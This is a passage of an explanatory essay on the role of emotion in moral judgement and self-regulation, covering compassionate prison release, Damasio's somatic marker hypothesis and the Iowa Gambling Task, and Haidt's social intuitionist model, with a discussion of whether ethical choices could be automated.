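# The role of emotion in moral judgement and self-regulation, and what it implies for automating ethical choices

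## What does it mean to say that moral judgement needs emotion?

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether feelings such as pity, anger and guilt help people tell right from wrong or get in their way. Since the 1990s psychologists and neuroscientists have studied the question experimentally, partly by testing patients whose brain damage has dulled their emotions. The answer matters for self-regulation, which means keeping one's conduct and feelings in line with one's own standards, including when tempted. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because some people argue that a system without emotion cannot judge well and so should not take over ethical choices.

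When a prisoner in England is dying, the prison governor may have to deal with an application for early release. *Early Release on Compassionate Grounds* (HMPPS, 2022) sets out the prison and probation service's rules. A terminally ill prisoner can qualify in the last few months of life if doctors advise that a hospice, a hospital or in some cases a home would be better. Release must not endanger the public, must serve a specific purpose, and cannot rest on facts that the sentencing court already knew. Doctors supply a diagnosis and, where they can, an estimate of life expectancy, but nobody may ask them whether release is appropriate. The governor may refuse a case that clearly misses the medical criteria. A case that meets them must go to headquarters whether or not the governor supports it, and the Secretary of State or a delegated official makes the final decision to release. The yearly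 numbers released from 2021 to 2025 were 11, 1, 7, 6 and 3, according to the ministerial answer in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Gloucester asks about compassionate release of prisoners* (2026). The ministry keeps no central count of applications.

Emotion could enter this decision at several points. The governor may feel pity on reading the specialist's report or anger on remembering the victim, and either feeling may influence what the governor writes. An unrelated quarrel at breakfast may influence it too. Under the rules for serious illness, one test is whether prison now causes suffering beyond the loss of liberty intended as punishment, and someone who felt nothing at another's pain might find that hard to assess. The governor presumably learned what cruelty is as a child, partly by feeling bad after hurting someone. Even after concluding that the man belongs in a hospice, the governor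 must still chase two medical reports and a care plan before the man dies, and emotion may provide the motivation to do so.

### Terms

An emotion is a short-lived response to something in particular, such as anger at an insult. It usually combines an appraisal of the situation, a bodily change, a feeling and a tendency to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker judges the bear to be dangerous, the heart speeds up, the fear feels unpleasant, and the hiker is ready to run. Theorists disagree about which of these parts is essential. Some identify emotions with feelings, some with evaluations and some with motives, and each view faces counterexamples. The disagreement matters for machines because a system that evaluates might come close to having an emotion if emotions are essentially evaluations, but would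 have much more difficulty if they are felt changes in a living body. The appraisal also separates emotions from reflexes such as blinking. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* points out, one person reacts to losing a job with anger and another with joy, depending on how each sees the loss.

A mood, such as gloom, has no particular object, or perhaps has the whole world as its object. Affect covers all states that are good or bad for whoever has them, including emotions, moods and simple liking or aversion. An integral emotion comes from the matter a person is deciding, like the governor's pity for the prisoner. An incidental emotion comes from something else but still influences the decision, like irritation left over from breakfast.

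A moral judgement evaluates someone's action or character. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, adds that the standard must be a virtue that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory, which separates moral judgements from judgements of skill or taste. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, offer the rule of thumb that people who judge an act immoral nearly always believe that someone should suffer for it, if only through gossip or exclusion. A person who merely prefers not to smoke does not believe that smokers should suffer for smoking.

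A moral intuition is a moral judgement that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the steps that led to it. Haidt's definition, which Lacewing quotes, also includes a sense of good or bad, like or dislike. Leaving that element out is safer, because including it would settle by definition whether intuitions are emotional. Haidt defines moral reasoning as consciously working through information about people to reach a moral judgement. The philosopher May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, also counts unconscious inference, as when a parent suddenly concludes that a son is on drugs without having consciously put the clues together. The governor's snap verdict can therefore count as reasoning for May but not for Haidt, and some of the disagreement over whether reason or emotion governs morality comes from this difference in definitions.

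Judging an act wrong is different from wanting to avoid it. The governor may sincerely judge that delay is cruel and still leave the form in a tray over the weekend. Internalists hold that a moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, explains that externalists think it motivates only a person who has a relevant desire. Even an internalist should hesitate to infer judgements from behaviour, because a stronger motive can outweigh the motivation a judgement brings. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, complains that researchers on brain damage often blur the distinction between judgement and motivation. The complaint is fair, because a patient who steals may know that stealing is wrong.

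Self-regulation draws on both sides of the distinction, since it requires a standard and the means to live up to it. People regulate their emotions. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, reads Aristotle as holding that people don't choose whether to become angry but have a say in whether they stay angry. People also consult their emotions. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, describes someone who knows that an acquaintance's racist remarks will make her furious and plans her week accordingly.

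### Five claims

People who say that moral judgement needs emotion, or rests on it, may have any of five claims in mind:

1. Emotion influences moral judgements. The governor's pity or anger changes the verdict.
2. People need emotion to learn morality. A child who never felt distress at another child's tears would not grow into a competent judge.
3. Emotion reveals morally relevant facts. Pity brings home to the governor a degree of suffering that the file only lists.
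4. Emotion moves people to act. Without it the governor would reach the right verdict and let the form lie.
5. Emotion is part of what a moral judgement is. To judge it cruel to keep the man in his cell is, at least in part, to feel something against it.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. *Sentimentalism* (Kauppinen, 2012) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* both make the same point about the family of theories that treat emotion as fundamental to ethics. The claims also need different evidence.

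To test whether emotion influences moral judgement, an experimenter changes what people feel, keeps the facts of the case fixed and looks for a shift in their verdicts. This is hard because anger at a theft comes with beliefs about the theft. May explains that defenders of emotion have therefore relied on studies of incidental disgust, which gives people no information about the case they are judging. Avramova and Inbar distinguish three possible results. Emotion may merely follow a moral judgement, make a wrong seem worse, or turn a matter of taste into a moral matter. They found ample evidence that emotion accompanies moral judgement, but very little that it turns matters of taste into moral ones. Rationalists, who trace moral judgement to reason, have always said that emotion can sway people, but they count it as a source of error.

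If people need emotion to learn moral judgement but not to exercise it, adults who lose emotion should keep their moral judgement, while people who lack it from the start should never fully acquire it. May holds a view of this kind, on which feeling may be necessary for normal moral development and for motivation, but not for mature judgement. *From ape empathy to human morality?* reopens the separate question of whether empathy in particular is necessary, an idea that the philosopher Jesse Prinz and others had rejected.

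Experiments can provide only part of the evidence that emotion reveals moral facts. Researchers can test whether people with ordinary emotions notice features of a case that others miss, but whether those features matter morally is a moral question that experiments alone cannot settle. Kauppinen trusts only some emotions. He thinks a feeling someone has from an impartial standpoint can justify a belief, while a flash of disgust may make a belief less justified. A more modest view, which Farina takes from the philosopher Christine Tappolet, is that emotions make a person's own values stand out more during deliberation.

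To test the claim about action, researchers need to measure both what people judge and what they do. The most informative cases would be people with weak emotions who judge as everyone else does but don't act on their judgements. Such cases would fit the view in Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser's *The role of emotion in moral psychology* (2009) that moral judgements come from people's understanding of causes and intentions, and that emotion often comes afterwards. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* describes the same possibility, that emotion could drive behaviour without contributing to the judgement.

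The claim that emotion is part of moral judgement is the hardest to test. Prinz and another philosopher, Hanno Sauer, argue that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, and that the judgements must therefore consist of emotions. Eggers doubts both premises and replies that the conclusion would not follow even if they were true. Emotion could be necessary without being part of the judgement. For example, a person has to understand what hurts others to apply a rule against harm, and people with blunted emotions may understand this poorly. Prinz and Sauer also end up defending only a weaker thesis than sufficiency, that emotions can alter moral judgements. If disgust causes a judgement, the judgement cannot be that same instance of disgust. It might be a second emotion, or it might be a belief, since emotions can change beliefs too, as fear does with people's beliefs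 about plane crashes. Experiments could at most make Prinz and Sauer's theory the best available explanation, and so far the rival theory, that moral judgements are beliefs which emotions sometimes influence, explains the same results.

### A short history

The modern dispute goes back to the eighteenth century. David Hume argued that moral judgements do not come from reasoning, because they move people to act and reasoning alone never does. Kauppinen objects that a process that does not motivate might still produce a state that does. Hume did not trust raw feeling either. He thought people had to correct their sympathies by taking up a "general" point of view, since otherwise a stranger's virtue would count for less than a friend's.

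Immanuel Kant rejected emotions as a foundation for morality because he considered them too unstable and too different from one person to the next. He gave moral credit only to acts done from duty, but he still gave a role to one feeling, respect for the moral law. Respect helps a person to take the law seriously and act on it, but it does not determine what the law requires. Prégent therefore overstates Kant's concession in concluding that even he could not keep emotion out of moral reasoning.

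Psychologists have shifted between reason and emotion in explaining moral judgement. Freud and the behaviourists gave conscious reasoning little credit for moral conduct, but from the 1960s Lawrence Kohlberg made it central. He presented people with dilemmas and scored the sophistication of their reasoning. In the best known, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg described six levels of moral reasoning, progressing from self-interest to principle, and wrote that "the moral force in personality is cognitive". By the 1980s other psychologists were rediscovering the role of feeling in everyday judgement, and in the 1990s this interest extended to morality. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in 1994 that bodily signals shaped by experience guide decisions. In 2001 Haidt attributed most moral judgements to quick intuitions, and the psychologist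 Joshua Greene soon argued that emotion drives some moral judgements and deliberation drives others.

### The argument against automation

Findings about patients with impaired emotion have suggested an argument about machines. An ethical choice is any choice on which a moral judgement bears, and flexible moral judgement is the ability to judge well in cases that no rule quite foresaw. The argument runs:

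1. People with impaired emotion lose flexible moral judgement, though they keep their intelligence and their knowledge of moral rules.
2. So flexible moral judgement needs emotion.
3. AI systems have no emotion.
4. So AI systems should not make ethical choices.

Critics can challenge every step of this argument. Eggers reads the patient studies as evidence that the patients make unusual moral judgements, not that they have lost the ability to make them. Brain damage seldom removes only emotion. Whether an AI system has emotion depends on the system and on which theory of emotion is right. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that only a flexible judge should make ethical choices, and someone who cares more about treating like cases alike might not accept it.

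The largest gap in the argument is between people and machines. Studies of patients could show that human beings need emotion to judge flexibly, but the argument requires that any decision-maker needs it. Eggers accepts that psychologists may call a condition necessary when they know of no exceptions, but he also observes that one can always conceive of another way to reach the same result. A person needs eyes to cross a cluttered room quickly, for instance, but a bat can do it in the dark.

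How much the gap matters depends on which of the five claims is true. If emotion merely influences verdicts, a judge without it might be better. Haidt stresses that he is describing how people judge, not recommending it, and he cites the psychologist Jonathan Baron's work on the disasters that moral intuitions have caused in public policy. If people need emotion to learn, a machine might learn from what people with emotions have written. If emotion reveals suffering, there may or may not be another way to detect it. If emotion motivates action, a program that carries out its own outputs may not need it. Only the claim that emotion is part of moral judgement closes the gap, and it does so by definition. A system without emotion would then make no moral judgements, but it would still be worth asking whether its decisions about dying prisoners were good.

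The word "make" in the conclusion hides a further difference, because a system can have more or less of the decision in its hands. Automation has three degrees:

- Advising: the system supplies information or a recommendation, and a person decides. A program might estimate life expectancy from the medical reports, much as the doctors now do without giving a view on release.
- Deciding subject to human review: the system reaches a decision, and a person can change it. The review has to be real and has to come in time. Headquarters normally decides within two weeks of receiving a complete application, and a prisoner whom the system wrongly refused might not live to see the correction.
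- Deciding alone: the system's decision takes effect and nobody examines the case. A tempting place to try this would be the first sift, where governors already have the power to refuse applications that clearly miss the medical criteria, and where a mistake might never reach anyone higher up.

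## How could bodily feelings guide a decision?

The best-known theory of how emotion helps people decide grew out of the case of one patient, called EVR in medical papers and Elliot in Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994).

### Elliot

Elliot had a benign tumour the size of a small orange, which grew from the membranes covering the brain and pressed on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed the tumour and the frontal tissue it had damaged. Scans afterwards showed damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. On the right, Elliot had also lost the white matter in the core of the lobe, so a large part of the right frontal cortex no longer worked. The areas for movement and language were intact, and so was the brain outside the frontal lobes.

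He recovered physically but could no longer run his life. He needed prompting to get ready for work in the morning. When sorting a client's documents, he might stop and read one of them all day, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him, and so did later employers. He collected junk. He went into business with a disreputable partner against his friends' warnings and lost all his savings when the venture went bankrupt. His marriage ended, and so did a brief second marriage to a woman his family and friends disapproved of. The authorities refused him disability payments until Damasio explained that brain damage had caused his failures.

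Standard tests did not reveal what was wrong with Elliot. His IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, attention, language and arithmetic were normal or better. He did well on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without notice, which most people with frontal damage find hard. He made sensible estimates when asked questions such as "How many giraffes are there in New York City?" Even his results on a personality test were normal.

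Damasio's team then checked whether Elliot had forgotten how people ought to behave. They asked whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost sure to get away with it, and he answered much as the researchers would have. In another test, he described what someone might do after a bank teller hands over too much money, considering the consequences more often than healthy people did. In an interview built on Kohlberg's dilemmas, including the one about Heinz and the drug, he scored between the fourth and fifth of five stages of moral reasoning. Only about 11% of middle-class American men reach the fifth by the age of 36. In one session he produced a long list of workable options and then added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

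Most of these tests required Elliot only to describe options. In life he had to choose one, see how other people responded and choose again. Damasio concluded that Elliot's reasoning failed at or near the point of choice. Elliot's case complicates the argument against automation, which starts from the premise that people with impaired emotion lose flexible moral judgement. As far as an interview could show, he reasoned about moral problems rather well, and most of the failures Damasio describes in detail were imprudent rather than immoral.

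Damasio was slow to notice anything unusual about Elliot's emotions, because Elliot was calm and quietly humorous and did not seem ill. But in many hours of conversation Elliot never showed sadness, impatience or frustration, even when telling the story of his ruin. Damasio felt he suffered more from hearing the story than Elliot did from telling it. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot told the researchers that subjects that had once moved him no longer did.

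By 1994 Damasio's group had studied twelve patients with similar damage, all of whom made poor decisions and showed flat emotion. Damasio inferred that the loss of emotion had helped to cause the poor decisions. This is plausible but risky, since the injury could have caused both problems separately. Damasio also compares Elliot to Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose character changed after an iron rod passed through his frontal lobes in 1848, but he admits that the surviving records cannot show for certain whether Gage had lost emotion too.

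### The somatic marker hypothesis

*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) proposes that emotion could help people decide because the brain reuses bodily reactions to past outcomes as signals about present options. Damasio called these signals somatic markers ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose, for example, that a woman once went into business with a charming man who cheated her.

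1. When she discovers the fraud, her heart races and her stomach turns. The outcome has caused a bodily state.
2. Her vmPFC stores a link between this type of situation and this type of bodily state. Other parts of the cortex hold the facts about what happened. The brain does not need to store the bodily state, because it can produce it again.
3. Years later another charming man suggests a partnership. She remembers the relevant facts, and at almost the same time her vmPFC revives the old bodily state.
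4. The revived state accompanies her mental picture of the partnership and marks it as bad. If she notices it, it works as an alarm. If she doesn't, it can still bias her against the offer.
5. She turns the offer down quickly, or looks at it much harder, and has more time to reason about her other options.

The brain can revive the state in two ways. In what Damasio calls the body loop, the vmPFC acts through structures such as the amygdala to change the heart, gut and other organs, and brain regions that monitor the body register the change. In the "as-if body loop", the vmPFC sends signals straight to those monitoring regions, which then behave as if the body had changed. Damasio thinks that the body loop evolved first but that people may now use the as-if loop more often. So a somatic marker need not be a feeling or involve the body below the neck.

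Markers matter because possibilities multiply quickly. Someone who has five options, expects five possible responses to each and has five possible replies to each response must compare 125 sequences. If markers rule out three options at the start, only 50 sequences remain, and it becomes manageable to weigh costs and benefits carefully. Damasio also thinks markers help people keep the important possibilities in mind while they reason. Without markers, all the options look about equally good, so a person might deliberate endlessly, as Elliot did over the filing, or choose on impulse.

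Damasio accepts that emotion often distorts reasoning, and he does not claim that it should make the decision. His hypothesis allows for such distortion. For example, if the second charming man is honest, the woman will miss out on a good partner because of her marker.

An early test used the skin conductance response, a small rise in sweating that researchers measure on the hand and treat as a sign of emotional arousal. Damasio's team showed people neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes responded to the disturbing pictures. Patients with vmPFC damage did not, although their sweat glands and nerves worked, since a loud noise or a deep breath made them sweat normally. The pattern also fits a prediction of the hypothesis, because Damasio thinks a sudden noise triggers the body through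 a simpler route that bypasses the cortex. However, the experiment involved no decisions, and because the researchers had chosen patients who already made bad decisions in daily life, it could not show how often people with such damage keep their judgement.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa then designed a card game to reproduce the patients' difficulties. The player receives $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. The player knows that some decks are worse than others, but doesn't know which ones or that the game will stop after 100 cards.

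| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Total won | Total lost | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 smaller ones | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 large one | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 smaller ones | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 large one | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B are the bad decks. They pay twice as much per card as C and D, but a player loses an average of $25 on each card drawn from them and gains an average of $25 on each card from C and D. A player who drew all 100 cards from the bad decks would lose $2,500, which is more than the loan. Deck B is especially tempting because nine cards out of ten win $100 and cost nothing.

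In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) compared six patients with vmPFC damage to 44 healthy people. The healthy players tried all the decks, gradually came to prefer the good ones and stuck with them from about halfway. The patients kept drawing mainly from the bad decks, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. In *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review of the evidence, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) add that Elliot never learned despite playing several times, while healthy people improved with each attempt.

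The patients might simply have loved winning or not minded losing. To check, the Iowa researchers made a version in which the good decks had larger immediate losses but even larger gains later. The patients did badly at this too, although a love of winning or an indifference to losing should now have led them to the good decks. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences of any kind, and called this "myopia for the future".

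Skin conductance seemed to show how bodily feelings guide a decision. Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1996), in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, measured it while seven patients and 12 healthy people played the game. Both groups sweated after wins and losses. With experience, the healthy players also began to sweat in the few seconds before they drew a card, and they sweated more before drawing from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

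Bechara, Damasio and colleagues then asked whether the response came before conscious knowledge (*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, 1997). They tested ten healthy people and six patients, stopping them every ten cards to ask what they thought was going on. The healthy players began to sweat before risky choices and to prefer the good decks while they still said they had no idea how the game worked. By about card 50, all of them had a hunch. About three of the ten never worked out a clear account of the game but still played normally. Three of the six patients worked it out but still chose badly.

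Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals can guide people towards good choices before they know why the choices are good, and that conscious knowledge may not be enough without those signals. If both conclusions were right, a person could understand a situation perfectly and still need something like emotion to act well in it.

### What do the players know?

The first conclusion depends on how well the researchers measured knowledge, since players may know more than their answers to vague questions show. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) therefore repeated the experiment with more sensitive questions, asking 20 healthy players for detailed judgements of each deck after every 20 cards. Players who were choosing well could nearly always describe the decks accurately enough to explain their choices. The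 detailed questions might have helped them work out the game, but 20 people whom Maia and McClelland tested with the original Iowa questions played just as well.

Damasio had reported that healthy people with superior memory and IQ could not state the net gain or loss from each deck, even when they tried to keep track aloud. This is compatible with Maia and McClelland's result, because a player can know that deck B is bad without knowing that it loses exactly $25 a card.

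Maia and McClelland also cast doubt on the second conclusion. Their healthy players, much like the three patients, reported accurate knowledge of the decks more reliably than they acted on it. Healthy people may return to a deck they think is bad to find out more, which is sensible in a game with unknown rules. A gap between knowledge and choice is therefore weak evidence that a bodily signal is missing.

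The Iowa researchers replied in 2005 that their central claim had always been that emotional signals help people to think, whether or not people are conscious of them. Damasio had allowed for conscious markers from the start. But Dunn and colleagues regard the reply as a retreat from the laboratory's earlier emphasis on unconscious guidance, and point out that it makes the hypothesis harder to distinguish from other theories of decision-making. Once a player consciously knows that a deck is bad, it is less clear what a bodily signal adds, because the sweating might be a result of that knowledge.

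Maia and McClelland's experiment removes the best reason for thinking that bodily signals indicate the answer before a player consciously knows it. It does not show that these signals play no part, since a player could have a hunch, put it into words when asked, and rely on both.

### What does the sweating mean?

The bad decks lose money over time, and they also have larger wins and losses than the good decks. In a 2002 experiment that Dunn and colleagues describe, Tomb and others separated these two differences by giving the good decks the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing them. Their sweating seemed to follow the size of the stakes rather than the quality of the choice. Damasio and his colleagues answered that somatic markers can be positive as well as negative. The theory does allow this, but skin conductance is poor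 at distinguishing good feelings from bad ones, so increased sweating before choosing either kind of deck is weak evidence for the theory.

Other results have been mixed. In 2004, Crone and colleagues tested 96 students on a modified version of the game and found that only the best third sweated more before choosing bad decks. The middle third learned to play well without this difference. When rhesus monkeys played a simpler game, the skin response was associated with waiting for the reward after they had decided. If people are similar, some of the sweating that researchers have interpreted as a warning may come from suspense about the reward.

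Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, reviewed 20 studies with 1,364 healthy participants and combined the results where they could. Across 15 studies, players with stronger anticipatory responses tended to choose better. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in the response account for about 5% of the variation in how well people played. In the eight studies that compared responses before good and bad decks, people sweated more before bad decks, but the correlation was only 0.10, or about 1% of the variation.

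Even the 0.10 may be too high. Two experiments with only 12 participants each reported large effects (0.73 and 0.77), while one with 445 participants found 0.09. Simonovic and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find nothing stay unpublished. They rated the studies as good overall, but none of the 20 reported calculating beforehand how many participants it needed, only four reported a standard procedure for measuring skin conductance, and ten either modified the card game or described their version too briefly. They concluded that the evidence somewhat supports the hypothesis, but that the response might accompany good play without causing it.

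Most of these studies also have a statistical problem. They average each player's responses over the whole game and then compare players, but the hypothesis is about what happens within one person before one choice. A pattern found across people may not hold within each person. Skilled typists, for example, type faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. In the card game, players who sweat more on average may simply be paying more attention.

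Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, separate the two effects. If P is the probability that a player draws the next card from a bad deck, the basic form of their model is:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × (card number) + b₂ × (player's average response) + b₃ × (response before this card − player's average response)

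The b₂ term compares players with one another, while the b₃ term compares each player's response before a particular card with that player's average. The b₃ term therefore comes much closer to testing Damasio's idea. The model also lets players differ in where they start and how fast they learn.

Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues applied the model to existing data from 49 people who made 4,900 choices in total. A player's average response did not reliably predict how often that player chose the bad decks. Unexpectedly, at the start of the game, a stronger response than usual before a card (one standard deviation above the player's average) raised rather than lowered the odds of drawing from a bad deck, by 14%. A player who would otherwise have chosen a bad deck half the time would do so about 53% of the time.

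This fits poorly with the idea that the response warns people off the riskier decks. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that the response reflects risk early in the game, before players have learned to heed it, and later steers them towards the safer decks. In their model the effect shrinks and then slightly reverses as the game goes on, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) and could easily be chance. The response might also reflect excitement about the larger stakes. The new method addresses the right question, but 49 people were too few for a clear answer.

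### Does the body have to take part?

A correlation between sweating and choice cannot show that one causes the other. A better test is to study people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. If the body loop matters, they should play badly.

Dunn and colleagues review several such studies. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, which damages the nerves controlling functions such as sweating and heart rate, played better than healthy people. Patients whose spinal cords were severed at the neck played as well as healthy people. The Iowa laboratory did find mild impairment in 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces the signals that nerves carry from the body to the brain, but in 2006 this finding was available only as a conference abstract.

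Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that these conditions leave some signals intact, such as those from hormones and the nerves of the face, or that the patients rely on the as-if loop. The second reply is weaker for autonomic failure, because people who have had it for a long time also lose tissue in brain regions that represent the state of the body. Dunn and colleagues object more generally that the hypothesis is very hard to disprove, because nobody could test a person who lacks both the as-if loop and every bodily signal.

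If the brain can use the as-if loop to simulate a bodily reaction instead of having one, then good decisions depend on a quick signal of value, and the body is only one possible source of that signal. Damasio's hypothesis therefore gives little support to the argument that a machine could not decide well because it has no bodily reactions.

### Why else might the patients choose badly?

Patients with vmPFC damage may play poorly because they cannot reverse a preference once they have learned it, rather than because they lack markers. The bad decks are better for the first few cards, before the heavy penalties arrive, so everyone has a reason to like them at first, but healthy players later change their minds.

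In 2005 the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by rearranging the cards so that the penalties came early and the bad decks never looked attractive. Patients with vmPFC damage then played about as well as healthy people. The Iowa laboratory's version with large immediate losses does not rule this explanation out, because its bad decks had the smaller immediate losses and might also have looked better at first. Difficulty in reversing a preference could also explain some of Elliot's behaviour, such as carrying on with a task long after he should have stopped, but it does not obviously explain why he chose a disreputable partner.

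Another possible explanation is a weakness in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. Hinson and colleagues had healthy people play a harder version of the game while remembering a string of digits. People played worse when they had to remember the digits, and their anticipatory skin responses were weaker. This suggests that the response depends partly on ordinary thinking, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the bodily signal comes first and thinking follows. But this cannot be the whole explanation for Elliot, who did well on tests of working memory.

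Dunn and colleagues also describe a patient, RMB, who had frontal damage and played badly despite normal emotional reactions to pictures. They take this as evidence that someone can play badly without any fault in the somatic markers. The evidence would be stronger if it came from more than one patient, and reacting to a picture is different from anticipating the result of a choice.

The game is also an imperfect model of real-life decisions. About 20% of healthy adults draw more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones, yet presumably most of them keep their jobs and savings.

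### What survives

Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, distinguish the evidence from brain-damaged patients that emotion matters to practical decisions from Damasio's account of how bodily signals guide decisions in everyone else, which people often confuse with it. The evidence from patients has held up better. Other laboratories have usually reproduced the basic pattern of choices in the game. When the Iowa laboratory tested 80 patients with damage in various brain regions, only those with damage to regions that feature in the hypothesis, such as the vmPFC and the amygdala, seemed impaired. It is reasonable to believe that the vmPFC helps people use past rewards and punishments when they choose, and that damage to it can ruin a life while leaving intelligence intact.

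The evidence for Damasio's mechanism is much weaker. Sweating before a choice is only weakly related to good play, nobody has shown that it causes good play, and some people play well with little feedback from the body. It is also uncertain whether the patients fail because they lack emotion. Their brains may instead have trouble updating the value of an option. This job can be described without mentioning emotion, and researchers have also given it to language models by having them play the same game.

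The game contains no moral question, because only the player can lose, and only play money is at stake. A completely selfish person could play it perfectly. At most, it tests one part of self-regulation, the ability to give up an immediate reward for a larger one later. Damasio believes the brain handles social problems with the same machinery it evolved for survival, danger and gain, and he may be right. But Elliot could fail at the card game and still reason well about the Heinz dilemma. Only experiments that give moral dilemmas to patients like him can show whether their moral judgement changes.

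Even a somatic marker that worked perfectly would not distinguish right from wrong. Suppose a prison governor once delayed a dying man's application for early release and now feels sick at the thought of delaying another. The feeling might come from the man's suffering or from a reprimand by headquarters. On Damasio's account, the marker would form and work the same way in both cases. It could push the governor to hurry just as hard when a quick decision was wrong as when it was right.

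## Are quick moral intuitions produced by emotion?

Haidt and Greene, unlike Damasio, set out to explain moral judgement in particular, and both were interested in judgements that people reach before they consciously reason. The speed of these judgements doesn't show that emotion produces them, because people do many things quickly without emotion, such as recognising a face or spotting a misspelt word.

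### The social intuitionist model

Haidt opens his 2001 article with a story about Julie and Mark, a sister and brother on holiday from college. They have sex once, using two kinds of contraception. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Most people who hear the story immediately say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional harm, then remember that the siblings used contraception and weren't harmed emotionally. Many eventually admit that they can't explain their judgement but still insist that the act was wrong.

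Haidt concluded that people who reason about a moral question are usually more like a lawyer building a case than a judge looking for the truth. His social intuitionist model has six links. Suppose that a prison governor and a deputy are considering a dying man's application for early release:

1. Intuitive judgement: the governor reads the file, and releasing the man immediately seems wrong.
2. Post hoc reasoning: the governor looks for arguments to support this verdict, such as the risk to the public.
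3. Reasoned persuasion: the governor puts these arguments to the deputy. Haidt thinks that arguments like these work, when they do, by triggering a new intuition in the listener rather than by their logic.
4. Social persuasion: the deputy comes to agree just because a respected colleague holds the view.
5. Reasoned judgement: the governor reasons to a conclusion that overrides the intuition. Haidt expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare.
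6. Private reflection: the governor imagines lying in the prisoner's bed, feels sympathy and now has two conflicting intuitions. The governor may follow the stronger one or use a principle to choose between them.

Haidt thinks links 1 to 4 of his model account for most moral judgement, while links 5 and 6 are rare except perhaps among philosophers. In the model, a person's reasoning changes other people's minds more often than their own.

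Haidt's definitions don't require a moral intuition to be an emotion. He counts intuition as a form of cognition and stresses that the contrast between intuition and reasoning is not one between emotion and cognition. An intuition has to present something as good or bad, which makes it a kind of affect, but it need not involve a racing heart or an urge to act. People often treat his theory as one about emotion, and he encourages this by writing of a "quick flash of revulsion" at the thought of incest.

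Much of Haidt's evidence comes from outside morality. People who watch a stranger for five seconds form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer. In another study, students with strong views on the death penalty readily accepted research that supported them and criticized research that did not. Haidt presents the model as a plausible alternative, not as an established fact. A 1993 study he did with two colleagues is more relevant. They asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. People's verdicts depended more on whether it would bother them to watch the act than on whether they thought it harmful. This connects the verdicts with feeling, but people may be bothered by an act because they already think it wrong.

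### Do people really run out of reasons?

Haidt calls it moral dumbfounding when people stubbornly stick to a moral judgement, with some puzzlement, even though they have no reasons for it. He and two colleagues studied it in 2000 by interviewing about 30 students at the University of Virginia, but they never published the results in a journal. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students heard the Heinz dilemma, which the researchers expected them to reason about calmly, and stories about incest and cannibalism. The researchers also asked them to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach, and to sign over their souls. An interviewer argued against whatever reasons they gave. At first 20% of the students thought it was acceptable for Julie and Mark, the siblings in the incest story, to have sex. By the end 32% did, and the rest still condemned it.

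Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that these people did have reasons and that the interviewer had talked them out of giving those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The idea that sex would not harm the siblings' relationship averaged 25, and the idea that it would have no bad consequences averaged 20.

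They then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the act. Nobody changed their verdict after hearing the counterarguments, but the average number of reasons they chose from a list fell from 2 to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 could believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons about harm. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm occurred.

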